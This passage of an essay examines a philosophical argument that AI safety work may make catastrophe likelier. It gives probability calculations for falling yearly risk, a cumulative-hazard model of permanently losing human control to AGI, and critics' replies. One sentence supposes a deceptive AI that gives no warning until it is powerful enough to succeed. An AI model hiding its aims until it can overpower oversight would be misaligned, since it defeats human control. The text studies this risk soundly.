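If safety is imperfect and the risk of failure stays constant, failure is almost certain eventually, even if the risk is small. For example, if the chance of failure is 10% every year, the chance of getting through *n* years without failure is 0.9ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows.

If the risk falls fast enough, failure may never happen. Suppose it starts at 10% and halves each year. The chance of never failing is

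0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × …,

which levels off at about 81%. Safety is imperfect every year, yet failure is far from certain.

*Survival Strategies* (2008) gives a shortcut for calculating the chance of surviving forever when the risk falls each year. If the logarithm of each year's chance of survival is a fixed fraction *b* of the previous year's, surviving forever is as likely as surviving 1/(1 − *b*) years at the first year's risk. For example, if *b* is one half and the chance of surviving the first year is 90%, surviving forever is as likely as surviving two years at that risk, which is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

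A risk that falls too slowly still makes failure certain, as when it is 1/10 in the first year, 1/11 in the second, 1/12 in the third and so on:

| Yearly risk | No failure in 10 years | No failure in 100 years | No failure ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 35% | 0.003% | 0% |
| 1/10, 1/11, 1/12 and so on | 47% | 8% | 0% |
| 10%, halving each year | 81% | 81% | 81% |

As long as the risk is below 100% every year, there is some chance of never failing if and only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total. The halving risks add up to 20%, while the total of the slowly falling ones grows without limit.

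Whether AGI's risk would fall like this depends on how safety research compares with the growth of AI's abilities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models this by summing the danger over the whole period of AI's rise into a cumulative hazard, *H*. The chance of avoiding a permanent loss of human control is e^(−*H*). In one scenario *H* is ln 4, which gives a 25% chance. If safety knowledge halved the hazard throughout, that chance would rise to 50%.

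The model separates the risk of spending time at a given level of capability from the risk of moving up to a higher one. Going slowly gives researchers longer to learn before each new level, but it also prolongs the time spent at levels that are already dangerous. Whether a slower pace helps therefore depends on the size of these risks and on how productive safety research is. If safety research halves the danger every year while growing capability doubles it, the yearly risk stays the same and failure is eventually certain.

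Falling risk isn't enough to defeat the whole argument either, because the damage a failure would do may be growing. If the choice is between a certain failure this year that kills 10,000 people and a risk that starts at 10% and halves each year, the answer depends on how fast the damage grows. If the death toll of a failure starts at 10,000 and grows by half each year, the falling risk amounts to about 3,500 expected deaths in total, so safety is clearly better. If the toll doubles each year until a failure would kill everyone alive, the total is about 18,000, and the early failure looks better.

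The early failure is better only if it ends the danger. The climber's first fall ends her climb, but companies may well go on building AI after a disaster that kills 10,000 people. In that case, refusing to make AI safer leads to the early deaths without ruling out the later, larger disaster. I think this is the biggest weakness in the comparison with the climber.

### What critics have said

Commenters on a forum post of Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's abstract soon raised some of these problems. One asked whether the argument was "just assuming the conclusion". That is a little unfair, since the conclusion needs all four premises, but the argument does depend heavily on the certainty of failure. Another admitted that their own alignment proposals were open to the criticism, then added that developers seemed to be rushing ahead even without promising alignment methods. If so, giving up safety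 work wouldn't keep AI weak, and the third premise would be doubtful.

In a related argument, Cappelen, Hawthorne and the philosopher Simon Goldstein suggest that preventing small AI accidents might make it harder to win support for a ban on dangerous research, because the public would get fewer warnings. Sterri and Skjelbred find this argument intuitively appealing but doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come. They also doubt that this approach would work, because companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, a very large one might come too late, and a deceptive AI might give no warning until it was powerful enough to succeed.

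In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they don't support causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. They want people to be ready to push for a ban when an accident happens, which is a much milder recommendation than withholding the chalk.

Two of the three philosophers behind the climbing argument also discuss several ways humanity might survive AI. Progress might stall, people might ban dangerous research, alignment might succeed, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. They accept that their risk estimate is an upper bound, because there may be other ways to survive that they haven't listed. So they treat the final catastrophe as something we might avoid.

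A reader also commented on the forum post that the paper overlooks pausing, which they called the central safety measure people are arguing for. A pause stops AI from becoming more powerful, so the third premise doesn't apply to it, just as it wouldn't apply to persuading the climber to come down. Cappelen and colleagues list bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that might follow from their argument. If they are right, the worrying measures are those that make people comfortable with building a more powerful system.
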